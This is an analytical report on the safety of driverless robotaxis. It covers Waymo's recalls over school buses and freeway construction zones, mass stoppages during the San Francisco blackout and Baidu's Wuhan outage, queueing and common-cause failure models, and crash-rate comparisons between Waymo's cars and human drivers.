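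In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether the remedy in an earlier recall works. It covers 2,895 vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, and NHTSA said that most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished the repair. This does not by itself show that the repair failed, because the period after it was much longer. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the repair, and about 34 weeks of classes followed. If the update had changed nothing, around four-fifths of the incidents would fall in the later period. If only 60% did, the weekly rate would have dropped by more than half. Even then, the remedy could fall short of NHTSA's standard, because a remedy is supposed to remove the defect.

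Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. This deserves some weight. If violations occur at random at an average rate of *r* per week, the chance of seeing none in *t* weeks is

e^(−*rt*)

which drops to 5% when *rt* is about 3. By early November the schools had held about 20 weeks of classes since March. A clean record over that time makes any rate above 0.15 a week unlikely, and that is a tenth of the earlier rate in Austin alone. But the result applies only to violations that somebody noticed and cited, and it assumes that districts and police were watching as closely as before.

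The company's other two defenses are harder to assess. It reports that none of the violations led to a collision, and in the recall filing it said the cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. By the same arithmetic, about 30 known violations without a collision are compatible with a collision risk of up to 10% per violation, which would be intolerable around children. The real risk may be far lower, but the absence of collisions in so few cases can't establish that.

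Waymo also says its cars behave better around school buses than human drivers do. Mauricio Peña, its chief safety officer, told CBS News that they safely handle thousands of school bus encounters a week, and that human drivers in Austin had been committing more than 10,000 violations a year. Waymo's two dozen violations in about half a school year would make roughly 50 in a full one, or 0.5% of the human total. Its cars therefore did better than humans only if they made up more than 0.5% of the vehicles that met a stopped bus in Austin. The threshold is higher if human drivers have improved, as Peña said the district had reported. Waymo's Safety Board reviewed how often humans pass school buses before it decided on the recall, but the company left those rates out of its filing, so outsiders can't check the claim. Human drivers do set a low standard. On January 12, four vehicles passed the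 bus while the Waymo was still stopped, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

### Freeway construction zones: three rounds of repairs

The school-bus recall covered software from August 20, 2025 onward, because an update had introduced the fault. Waymo gave the construction-zone recall a start date of March 17, 2022, more than three years before its robotaxis began serving freeways in November 2025. The software apparently had this weakness all along, but it caused trouble only once the cars were driving on freeways.

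On April 11, 2026, a Waymo in Phoenix drove past a ramp closure sign into a planned construction zone, and five more did so on April 19. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had given the cars better information about closures. On May 18, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Some of these trips frightened passengers. Police chased one of the cars in May, and a passenger, Elliot Slade, told reporters that it had sped up among construction signs and flashing lights, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

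The two groups of incidents needed different remedies. A car can avoid a planned closure if someone puts the closure on its map, and the April measures may have worked well for that. They would help less when a car had to recognize a line of cones itself. Waymo restricted freeway driving again on May 19 and decided on a recall on June 8.

The software update made the cars better at recognizing construction zones, gave those zones more priority over other freeway hazards, and slowed the cars when they might be inside one. Waymo also enabled remote staff to give more help to a car that had entered a zone. It began updating the fleet on June 16 and finished by June 29. In its amended filing with NHTSA, Waymo wrote that it began returning to freeways on June 25, four days before the last cars had received the new software, although press reports put the return in July.

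By autumn, Waymo's cars were entering closed lanes again. Its next recall filing listed eight incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) cited a November 5 incident in which three Waymos entered a construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The accounts are consistent if the first eight incidents include those three entries. But the DMV's published account includes no entry on November 9, so one of the dates may be wrong.

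There were thirteen entries in the 38 days from April 11 to May 18 and eleven in the 40 days from October 1 to November 9. These numbers are very similar, but the comparison is rough at best because the recalled fleet was 16% larger in November, freeway service had expanded to Austin in September, and "closed freeway lanes" is a broader category than "freeway construction zones". Press accounts of the filing include no incidents from July to September. The repair may have worked for three months until the cars met new kinds of closure, or Waymo's review may have gone back only to October 1. Even so, it would be hard to argue from these figures that the June repair had solved the problem.

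On November 11 the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways, saying that they "pose an imminent hazard to public safety", as CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports. The DMV noted that the November incidents happened after Waymo had taken corrective action in response to those in May. The ban stays until Waymo demonstrates that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations.

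Waymo pointed out that the construction-zone entries had caused no injuries or collisions, and it suspended freeway trips in its other markets too. On November 19 it filed the recall for driving in closed freeway lanes, alongside the one for police hand signals. A spokesperson called the two recalls "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach", according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. This was Waymo's third round of measures against much the same fault in seven months.

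### Limits instead of software

Sometimes the fastest fix is to stop driving where the fault appears. Waymo tightened its limits for flooded roads on the same day that an empty car reached deep water and kept driving. The school-bus fix took 56 days, while this one didn't require diagnosing the software. Waymo could have set a similar limit in Austin, where the school district had named the hours, but those hours cover the morning and evening rush and were presumably valuable to a taxi company.

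The April restrictions apparently had gaps too. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News. Its recall filing that month contained only the interim limits, and NHTSA told the company to submit an amended report describing the actual remedy.

### Why a quick repair can miss variants

"Passing a stopped school bus" describes a result that many different errors can produce. The software may fail to recognize the bus, misread its lights or prioritize another goal, or a remote worker may supply a wrong answer. An update that corrects one of these errors leaves the others in place, and someone who sees a robotaxi pass a stopped bus can't tell whether the cause is the old fault or a new one.

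Engineers usually start from the recorded incidents. They reproduce each one in simulation, change the software until the simulated car behaves correctly, and check that the change hasn't broken anything else. This is good evidence that the fix works in situations that closely resemble the recorded ones, but much weaker evidence that it works at the next construction site, where the crew may set out its cones differently.

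Waymo's June remedy had a limit of this kind. Its filing describes an improved response to emergency vehicles "when the AV detects that it may be in a construction zone". The encounter with the Highway Patrol's rolling roadblock happened on Interstate 280 in San Francisco on November 6. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes video of an officer swerving in front of the robotaxi to slow it down. The published accounts do not place this encounter in a construction zone. If it happened outside one, the improvement would not have applied, even though every car in the fleet had it.

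A broader rule might catch more variants. Waymo could, for example, have its cars slow down and stay behind any police vehicle that drives slowly with its lights on. But each broad rule also applies in situations nobody had in mind. The rule against holding up buses is sensible in general, but it led cars to drive past children.

Testing a repair on the road takes far longer than installing it. In the spring Waymo's cars entered construction zones about 2.4 times a week. By the formula above, it would take more than 12 weeks of freeway driving without an entry to show with 95% confidence that the rate had dropped to a tenth of that. Waymo began to bring the cars back nine days after it started the update, so it must have relied mainly on simulation and test driving. It could do the remaining weeks of driving with trained staff behind the wheel, as it is now doing, but it would have to keep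 its taxi service off the freeway in the meantime.

### Tesla: a repair that depends on drivers

Unlike Waymo's system, Tesla's Autopilot only assists a human driver, and its December 2023 recall concerned drivers who stopped paying attention while using it. Tesla updated the software to give more warnings and check attention more strictly. Such an update can reach every car and still fail, because it works only if drivers respond to it, and some will learn to satisfy the checks while looking at something else. Investigators who want to know whether the update worked must therefore study drivers' behavior as well as the code.

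Waymo owns its cars and took them off the freeways within a day of the May incidents. Tesla's customers own their cars and have paid for the features, so withdrawing a feature while engineers look for a fault would be a much bigger step.

Tesla's robotaxis have no driver, so their defects should be easier to compare with Waymo's. NHTSA opened an investigation into the Cybercab one day after its launch in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*. An investigation doesn't mean the regulator has found a defect, and how quickly it was opened doesn't show how serious any problem is.

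### What the counts leave out

Waymo's school-bus filing mentions 12 citations between September 25 and November 14, 2025, about half the 25 cases that the Austin and Atlanta districts had counted by late November. Both figures can be right, because Waymo included only citations that it linked to the fault in its August release, while the districts counted every car that failed to stop. Some of those cases will have led to no citation, and others came too early to be included or had another cause.

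The filings also do not report exposure, meaning the number of chances the cars had to make the mistake. Miles are a poor substitute for the number of stopped school buses the cars met or the number of freeway closures they passed. Seven entries on one day could mean that seven cars met a confusing set of cones and all failed, or that hundreds met the cones and seven failed, which would be a very different defect.

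Whether these faults become known also depends largely on who sees them. Companies must report robotaxi collisions, but that requirement does not cover a car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone. When NHTSA opened its school-bus investigation, its summary listed one report from the news media and none from the manufacturer. The bus in the January 12 case carried cameras that record vehicles passing its stop arms. Closed freeway lanes usually have no such cameras, and the public learned of the incidents there partly from a frightened passenger and a video on social media.

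Waymo could fill most of these gaps from its own data. It found the first school-bus case through its monitoring, and its cars record what they detect, so it could search its logs for every stopped bus and closure and publish how often the cars responded incorrectly. Without such figures, a long list of recalls is ambiguous, because a company that looks hard for faults and reports them promptly will have more recalls than one that doesn't look, even if its cars are safer.

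## When many vehicles stop at once: cases and calculations

Waymo's recalled cars made the same mistakes on different days and in different places. A shared cause can also stop many cars within the same hour. The stopped cars then block each other, wait for the same few remote assistants and get in the way of ambulances, so they cause far more trouble than the same number of cars stopping on separate days.

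### San Francisco, December 20, 2025

During the San Francisco blackout, some of Waymo's cars stood at dark traffic lights until remote staff confirmed that they could go. In a filing with California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. Some signals were dark by noon, and the cars handled them without notable trouble for about five hours. At around 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose well above their usual number and staff took longer to answer. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m.

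The fleet logged 1,593 stops in which a car stood for at least two minutes and could not proceed without outside help. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and a summary by SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, both reported this as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but the figure counts stops, about two per car. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the remaining cars. Waymo cautions that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The count also excludes stops shorter than two minutes, including any that blocked an intersection.

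According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Even if every long stop had happened at a dark signal, there would have been fewer than one long stop for every four crossings. The cars therefore crossed most dark signals without a long stop, but the long stops were still enough to block streets across the city.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the effects on the city. Between 2 p.m. and midnight, people reported 42 incidents involving driverless cars, compared with 6 on the previous Saturday. In seven, Waymos blocked public transit vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes. An ambulance dispatched at 5:14 p.m. met a disabled Waymo on the way and arrived 40 minutes late. Another Waymo completely blocked a street that a fire crew needed to reach a burning building.

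One incident does not fit the overload explanation. At 2:20 p.m., more than two and a half hours before the surge in requests, firefighters reached the burning substation and had to move a Waymo that was blocking traffic.

Waymo's telephone line for emergency services was also overloaded. Dispatchers at the city's 911 center called it 31 times for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, mostly on hold, and one call lasted 53 minutes. The center was receiving about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day, so it could hardly spare the staff. A similar problem had occurred on June 8, 2025, when dispatchers made five calls to Waymo, totaling 38 minutes, without getting an effective response.

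The city's figures are probably too low, because its staff prioritized emergencies over paperwork. The city also admits that it often cannot separate the harm done by stopped robotaxis from the harm done by the blackout.

Most of the reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended rides. The suspension prevented new trips, but cars already on the road still had to cross dark intersections to reach a depot or parking space. Waymo had been returning cars to depots since about 3 p.m. because the blackout had also hit some of its facilities.

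Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, called the event an "operational management failure" in The Independent's *Waymos blocked roads and caused chaos during San Francisco power outage*. He did not see it as a failure of the cars' software, and he argued that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble started. Almost an hour passed between the surge and the suspension, which supports his criticism of the delay. But Waymo's engineers had also designed the cars to wait in the road for an answer, so the software contributed to the failure.

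### How a short queue becomes a long one

An invented example shows why the trouble can start so suddenly. Suppose a company runs 1,000 cars and has 20 remote assistants on duty, each of whom needs 30 seconds to deal with a request. Together they can answer 20 × 120 = 2,400 requests an hour. (The real ratio may be similar. KQED reports that Waymo employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars in March 2026, although SFCTA's account of the same hearing has the company declining to give the ratio.)

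On a normal day each car sends one request an hour. The assistants are busy about 42% of the time, and if the requests arrive at random, fewer than one in 2,000 has to wait.

Now a blackout begins, and each car sends a request after every 6 minutes of driving. If nobody had to wait, this would produce more than 9,000 requests an hour, nearly four times what the assistants can handle. The queue does not grow forever, though, because a car that is waiting sends no new requests. It settles at the point where every assistant is always busy. The assistants then need 1,000/2,400 of an hour, or 25 minutes, to answer each car once. A car spends 6 of those 25 minutes driving and half a minute being helped, so it waits for the other 18.5. In general, the average wait *W* is

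*W* = *N* × *s* / *c* − *s* − *d*

where *N* is the number of cars, *c* the number of assistants, *s* the time per answer and *d* the driving time between requests. If the result is negative, there is little or no queue. At any moment during the blackout, about 740 of the 1,000 cars are standing still and waiting for an answer.

| Invented case | Average wait | Cars waiting at any moment |
|---|---|---|
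| Normal day, one request per hour | Almost none | Almost none |
| Blackout, a request after every 6 minutes of driving | 18.5 minutes | 740 |
| The same, with 40 assistants | 6 minutes | 480 |
| The same, with 20 assistants and only 500 cars on the road | 6 minutes | 240 |
| 1,000 cars and 20 assistants, a request after every 24 minutes | Under 1 minute | Fewer than 50 |

According to the formula, the assistants keep up as long as the cars drive for more than 24.5 minutes between requests, so the number of requests can more than double from its normal level before delays appear. This threshold may be why Waymo's cars coped with dark signals all afternoon and then got into difficulty around 5 p.m. When the time between requests falls below 24.5 minutes, a queue forms quickly. If all the cars in the example met dark signals at the same moment, half of the final queue would build up in about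 4 minutes.

Extra staff would therefore have to be available almost at once. At the San Francisco hearing in March 2026, Waymo's Chinmay Jain said the company could increase the supply of remote assistance to match demand. Another Waymo representative could not say how many staff were hired for surges. City supervisors also objected that some of the assistants work in the Philippines. By this calculation, their location matters much less than how many can start within minutes.

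Eliminating the wait in the example would take about 77 assistants. Reducing the number of requests is much cheaper, and Waymo did this after the blackout. By the end of January, it could mark a region as having lost power, so that cars there send fewer requests about dark signals. It also had an internal alert that goes off when such requests suddenly increase. The alert should help the company take cars off the road earlier, which also shortens the queue.

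Real traffic is worse than the formula suggests because stopped cars can block one another, as Smith noticed some robotaxis doing in images of the blackout. A car that has received its answer still cannot move if the car in front is waiting for one, so the order in which the assistants answer matters. He suspects this order is hard to manage when the software and the remote staff treat each car separately. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, which relays an investigation by Fast Company magazine, mentions six Waymos blocking an intersection at Fisherman's Wharf and seven more blocking a road at Alamo Square.

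### Wuhan, March 31, 2026

At 8:57 p.m. on March 31, 2026, police in Wuhan, China, began receiving calls about driverless cars from Baidu's Apollo Go that had stopped in the middle of the road. *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption* (Zhang, 2026) describes videos of cars stopped on major roads and elevated highways with their hazard lights flashing while other drivers steered around them. A traffic officer put the number of stopped cars at 100 or more, according to *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, a Reuters report in The Standard.

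It is unclear what share of the fleet stopped. 星岛头条's *萝卜快跑故障后 传官方停发自动驾驶新牌照* (2026) gives Apollo Go about 400 cars in Wuhan, while Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* gives more than 1,000. A hundred stopped cars would then be about a tenth to a quarter of the fleet.

The police reported no injuries, but the danger was greater than in San Francisco because some cars stopped on fast roads. Internet Info Agency (2026) reported rear-end collisions behind them on the city's Third Ring Expressway. One passenger, a Mr. Lu, told Chinese media that his car stopped on an elevated road with trucks speeding past on both sides, according to HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？*. Calls from the back-seat screen kept disconnecting. After nearly two hours the car drove itself to the shoulder, and he left at about 11 p.m., when police and Apollo Go staff arrived. But another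 passenger reached customer service within seconds by pressing the SOS button.

The police gave only a preliminary finding of "system failure", which rules out very little. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (凤凰网, 2026) says, without naming a source, that the cars lost their connection to the company's cloud platform and responded by stopping where they were, as their minimal risk condition. Experts cited by Internet Info Agency also suspected a broken communication link, and customer service told passengers that the network was at fault. Mr. Lu's car later drove to the shoulder, which suggests that its sensors and steering still worked. All this fits a lost connection, but it would also fit a faulty command or a software fault on Baidu's servers.

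On April 2 a city transport official promised that the authorities would publish their conclusions, which would settle the matter. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported on September 5 that Apollo Go had still not disclosed the cause or explained what it had changed.

In San Francisco, Waymo's cars could reach the remote staff but had to wait their turn, so more assistants would have helped. If Apollo Go's cars in Wuhan did lose their connection to the cloud platform, extra assistants would have made no difference. The cars would have needed to find a safe place to stop on their own, an ability that a draft Chinese standard would now require.

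Stopping in place is reasonable for one car whose sensors have failed, since driving on without them could be worse, but it is a bad response for a hundred cars with working sensors on a ring road. A designer who tests the rule on one car at a time can easily miss this, because a single stopped car causes only a small jam and a technician can soon reach it.

Apollo Go suspended its entire Wuhan service on April 1. By early August, passengers could order cars again in three districts, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). In the meantime, Chinese authorities reportedly stopped issuing new permits to the whole industry. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, suggests that system-wide failures may be harder for robotaxi companies to deal with than isolated incidents. The four-month closure supports this, although Cruise lost its driverless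 permits after a single crash.

### Crowds and floods

The shared cause can be traffic or weather rather than a technical fault. On July 4, 2026, crowds, heavy traffic and unexpected road closures trapped Waymos after San Francisco's fireworks. KQED (2026) reports that more than 30 got stuck in the only parking area for the show and blocked it for hours. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026) gives a count of around a dozen and adds that some were stuck so long that their batteries ran out. On November 18, heavy rain flooded streets in the same city. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that Waymo paused the service after robotaxis blocked intersections, apparently because they would not drive through the water.

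The flood stoppages may be partly a side effect of the tighter limits for flooded roads that Waymo set in April. Stopping at water is safer for passengers than driving in, but when a storm floods many streets at once, many cars stop.

### The same average, a very different worst day

Engineers often describe reliability with an average failure rate, which can hide the difference between separate and shared failures. In another invented fleet, of 5,000 cars, each car fails on one day in 10,000. The fleet averages 5,000/10,000 = 0.5 failures a day, whether the cars fail separately or all together.

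| | Cars fail independently | Cars always fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Days with at least one failure | About 4 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Cars stopped on the worst day in 27 years | About 5 | 5,000 |

If the cars fail independently, ten or more would stop on the same day about once in 16 million years. If they always fail together, the company goes 27 years on average without a failure, and then every car stops.

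The second fleet also does more harm for the same number of failures. Suppose recovery crews can clear 50 cars an hour. When cars fail one by one, a crew might clear each within an hour, so 5,000 failures block the roads for about 5,000 car-hours. When all 5,000 stop together, the crews need 100 hours to clear them, and the average car blocks the road for 50 hours. The total is then 250,000 car-hours, 50 times as many, not counting delays to ambulances stuck behind the cars.

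Real systems lie between these extremes. The beta-factor model, which engineers developed in the 1970s for nuclear reactors, describes the mixture with one number, β (beta), the share of a unit's failures that come from a common cause. If a unit fails with probability *q*, the shared part is β*q* and the independent part is (1 − β)*q*. For two units that back each other up, the probability that both fail is approximately

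P(both fail) ≈ β*q* + ((1 − β)*q*)²

Suppose a car has two mobile connections, each of which is down for one minute in 1,000. If they fail independently, the car is cut off for one minute in a million. If just 5% of the failures are shared, for example because both connections use the same cell tower, it is cut off for about 51 minutes in a million. Shared failures account for almost all of that time, so adding a third connection through the same tower would barely help. Moving one connection to a different network could help a lot.

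Cars with identical software fail at the same time only if they share a trigger as well as a fault, so identical software alone does not give a fleet a β of 1. Every Waymo car had the school-bus fault, but the cars failed one by one as each met a bus. A cloud platform outage or a blackout, by contrast, affects many cars in the same minute.

The model's main weakness is that a common cause in it stops either every car or none. The San Francisco blackout affected only cars in the districts that lost power, and most of those kept moving at least part of the time. Partial stoppages may also be far more frequent than the invented fleet's one day in 27 years, since San Francisco had three in eleven months.

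### Separate designs can fail together

A city could try to reduce shared failures by licensing several companies, each with its own software. This works well only if the programs make different mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 programs to the same specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. After every program passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran each one on a million more cases and compared its answers with those of a reference program.

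Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same case about 126 times in the million cases, a figure derived from the test statistic Knight and Leveson reported. This happened 1,255 times, and in two cases eight programs failed together.

Different programmers made mistakes in the same places without copying from each other, because some parts of the problem were harder. For example, more than one program compared the cosines of two angles where the specification required comparing the angles. The two comparisons agree in exact mathematics, but a computer's rounding sometimes makes them differ.

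The experiment used students and fairly small programs, so its numbers are a poor guide to robotaxis. Its lesson about hard cases probably still applies, since a rolling roadblock or a half-hidden police officer is likely to be difficult for any company's software. Competing robotaxis may also depend on the same mobile network and power grid. Still, 1,255 shared failures in a million cases is a small number, and a second company would probably have kept some cars moving in Wuhan.

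Researchers have studied the same problem outside engineering, in cases where many organizations rely on one algorithm. In *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan modeled companies that rank job applicants. They showed that an algorithm can be more accurate than human evaluators for any single company, yet lead to worse hiring overall when all the companies use it. Human evaluators make different mistakes, so one company may notice a good candidate whom another has missed, while companies that share an algorithm all miss the same person.

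That result comes from a mathematical model, but there is also evidence from real systems. In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) examined commercial systems for text, images and speech on 11 datasets. They found that some people received a wrong result from every available system, and that improving individual systems rarely made such cases less common.

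On the road, a shared perception flaw could concentrate risk on particular people in the same way. If a driverless car has trouble recognizing someone in an unusual wheelchair, every other car with that software will too, and this person will encounter those cars day after day. Human drivers concentrate the risk less, because when one fails to look, the drivers who follow usually do.

### Human drivers share causes of error too

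Human drivers do not fail independently either. Ice, fog and low sun affect everyone on a road at once, and drinking raises the risk across a whole city on New Year's Eve. The San Francisco blackout itself caused congestion among human drivers, and police had to direct traffic by hand at some intersections. Waymo blames the dark signals for most of the gridlock. The company has an interest in saying so, but no one can disprove the claim from San Francisco's own records.

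The difference between human drivers and identical software is mainly one of degree. Suppose 5,000 human drivers each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of crashing on a normal day, and an icy morning multiplies that risk by ten for all of them. The expected number of crashes rises from 0.5 to 5, still a small fraction of the 5,000 drivers. The ice doesn't affect everyone equally, because some people slow down, some stay at home and some have better tires. Vehicles running identical software vary much less in how they respond to the same conditions.

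A company can also correct identical cars all at once. After the blackout, Waymo sent every car an update on how to handle power outages, while no authority could retrain all of San Francisco's human drivers that quickly. A company can also coordinate its cars during an emergency, as Waymo did on the evening of the blackout when it directed them to pull over and then brought them back to the depots in waves. But such orders need a network connection, and if the reports of a lost cloud link in Wuhan are right, Apollo Go had lost the one it needed.

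## Crash rates: are driverless cars safer than human drivers?

On city streets, Waymo's robotaxis are in far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, according to both the company's own studies and an independent one. There is much less evidence on deaths. There is hardly any evidence on other companies' crash rates, because calculating a rate requires mileage and, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that releases its driverless mileage.

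### How researchers build a human benchmark

Comparing robotaxis with human drivers requires crash counts and miles driven for each. The hard part is making sure both crash counts cover the same kind of event on the same kind of road.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, explains in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that robotaxi companies must report minor collisions that people would not. Until a rule change in 2025, these included a car scraping its underside while turning into a parking lot. Human drivers generally have to report only injuries or damage above about $1,000, and around half of all crashes go unreported.

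Researchers have dealt with unreported human crashes in different ways. Waymo focuses on more serious outcomes, such as injuries and airbag deployments, which companies must always report. It also adjusts the human injury rate for missing reports. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, so Waymo divides the recorded human rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. IIHS instead excluded robotaxi crashes that human drivers would probably not have reported.

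Crash rates also depend on whether one counts crashes or crashed vehicles. If two human drivers each cover 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. A robotaxi company counts only its own vehicles and miles, so the right human figure is crashed vehicles per mile. In the United States in 2022, there were 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, compared with 1.9 crashes. Using the lower figure would make robotaxis' crash rate relative to humans' look more than 70% higher than it is.

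Finally, a fair comparison has to account for the roads each group drives on. Suppose human drivers in a county have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 elsewhere, and do a fifth of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8. For a robotaxi fleet that does 70% of its driving downtown, the fair benchmark is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.8. If the fleet has 3 injury crashes per million miles, its rate is slightly above the county average but 38% below the fair benchmark. Waymo makes this adjustment using data on where its cars drive, and it leaves freeways out of the benchmark.

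### What the studies found

The main peer-reviewed study is Waymo's own. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers 56.7 million miles driven without a human driver through January 2025. Waymo's cars had significantly lower rates than human drivers of injury crashes, crashes with an airbag deployment, and crashes with a suspected serious injury or death. The largest reduction was at intersections, where the rate of injury crashes was 96% lower (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common than among human drivers.

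Waymo has since applied the same methods to more driving. Its newest figures run to June 2026 and cover 271.3 million miles in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

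The estimate for injury crashes is more precise than the one for serious injuries and deaths. Waymo's totals imply about 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 1,024. A simple Poisson calculation, which treats the benchmark as exact, puts the reduction between 79% and 85%. The figure for serious injuries and deaths comes from three crashes, compared with an expected 58, so the reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%.

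Independent support came in July 2026 from an IIHS study led by Eric Teoh, with Kidd and Riexinger. They started with crash reports from several companies for 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates, crashes off public roads and cases in which the automation was off. That left 736 crashes. They judged that people would have reported only 22% of these to the police, including 64 that involved a Waymo with no human driver. Jacobs reports in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that these 64 crashes, over about 50 million miles, make a rate of 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a plausible range of 60% to 76% by the same Poisson calculation.

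IIHS also found 81% fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's figure. But the results for individual cities differ a lot. IIHS put Waymo's overall crash rate 4% above the human rate in Austin, where the cars had driven too little for a firm result, and 35% below it in San Francisco. Waymo's own figures show 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two studies counted different outcomes over different years, and Waymo's adjustment for dense districts may also explain part of the gap. Its human benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than three times the one for Phoenix, so the San Francisco result depends heavily on the accuracy of that benchmark.

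The reinsurance company Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare liability insurance claims. Their first study covered 3.8 million miles and found 76% fewer property-damage claims and no bodily-injury claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the second study, which covered 25.3 million miles, found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for the overall driving population.

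Claims reflect fault better than crash reports do, because people generally claim against a party they believe is at fault. A Waymo hit from behind at a red light counts against the company in the crash studies but will usually produce no claim against it. That may be why the reductions in the larger claims study are somewhat bigger than those in the crash studies. However, claims are a less reliable measure if people are quicker or slower to claim against a large company than against another driver.

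### Which crashes remain

The reductions are uneven across crash types. In the data to June 2026, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where the benchmark predicts 404. They had 88 rear-end injury crashes, where the benchmark predicts 169, and these now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

In most collisions involving Waymo's cars, the other vehicle runs into the Waymo. Kidd and Riexinger found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often. A driverless car can't be distracted by a phone, which helps it avoid hitting the car ahead, but it has much less influence over the driver behind. The 40% reduction weakens the complaint that robotaxis brake so oddly that people keep running into them, at least for crashes serious enough to report.

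*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reaches a compatible result without using mileage data. It takes the crash reports from every company that files them and compares their mix of crash types with that of human drivers. If intersection crashes fall more than crashes overall, they make up a smaller share of the total. This method can include companies that withhold their mileage, but it cannot show whether any of them is safe, because the mix would be the same if crashes of every type were ten times as frequent.

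### How far the results can be trusted

Most of these studies depend on information from Waymo. Even the independent IIHS researchers used the company's crash reports and mileage. The law requires the crash reports, and a serious crash usually leaves a police report, so Waymo would have difficulty hiding many serious crashes. Waymo reports its mileage voluntarily, but it would have to overstate the figure more than fivefold to show an 82% reduction if its cars actually crashed as often as human drivers.

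The correction for unreported human crashes is a bigger source of doubt, since it relies on a national estimate that may not fit these cities. But without any correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo applies no correction to airbag crashes, for which the reduction is just as large.

Quartz (2026) reports another objection, that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped. The company chooses its cities, and none of those in the data gets much snow. According to Jacobs, half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on streets with speed limits under 25 mph, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Crashes on slower roads are milder. Adjusting for location corrects for some of this, but Waymo cannot adjust for time of day because the human mileage data are yearly averages. Waymo had a larger share of its crashes in the dark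 than human drivers did. This could be because its cars perform worse at night or because people take more taxis then.

The results do not apply to freeways, where Waymo says it has driven too few miles for a comparison. Its cars repeatedly entered closed freeway lanes in 2026.

Some critics object to using the average human driver as the benchmark, because that average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or texting, and many people who drive old cars. Swiss Re and Waymo accounted for the age of the cars by comparing Waymo's claims with those for cars from model years 2018 to 2021. The reductions fell only slightly, to 86% for property damage and 90% for bodily injury. A benchmark of sober, attentive drivers would be harder to build, because nobody records how many miles people drive sober.

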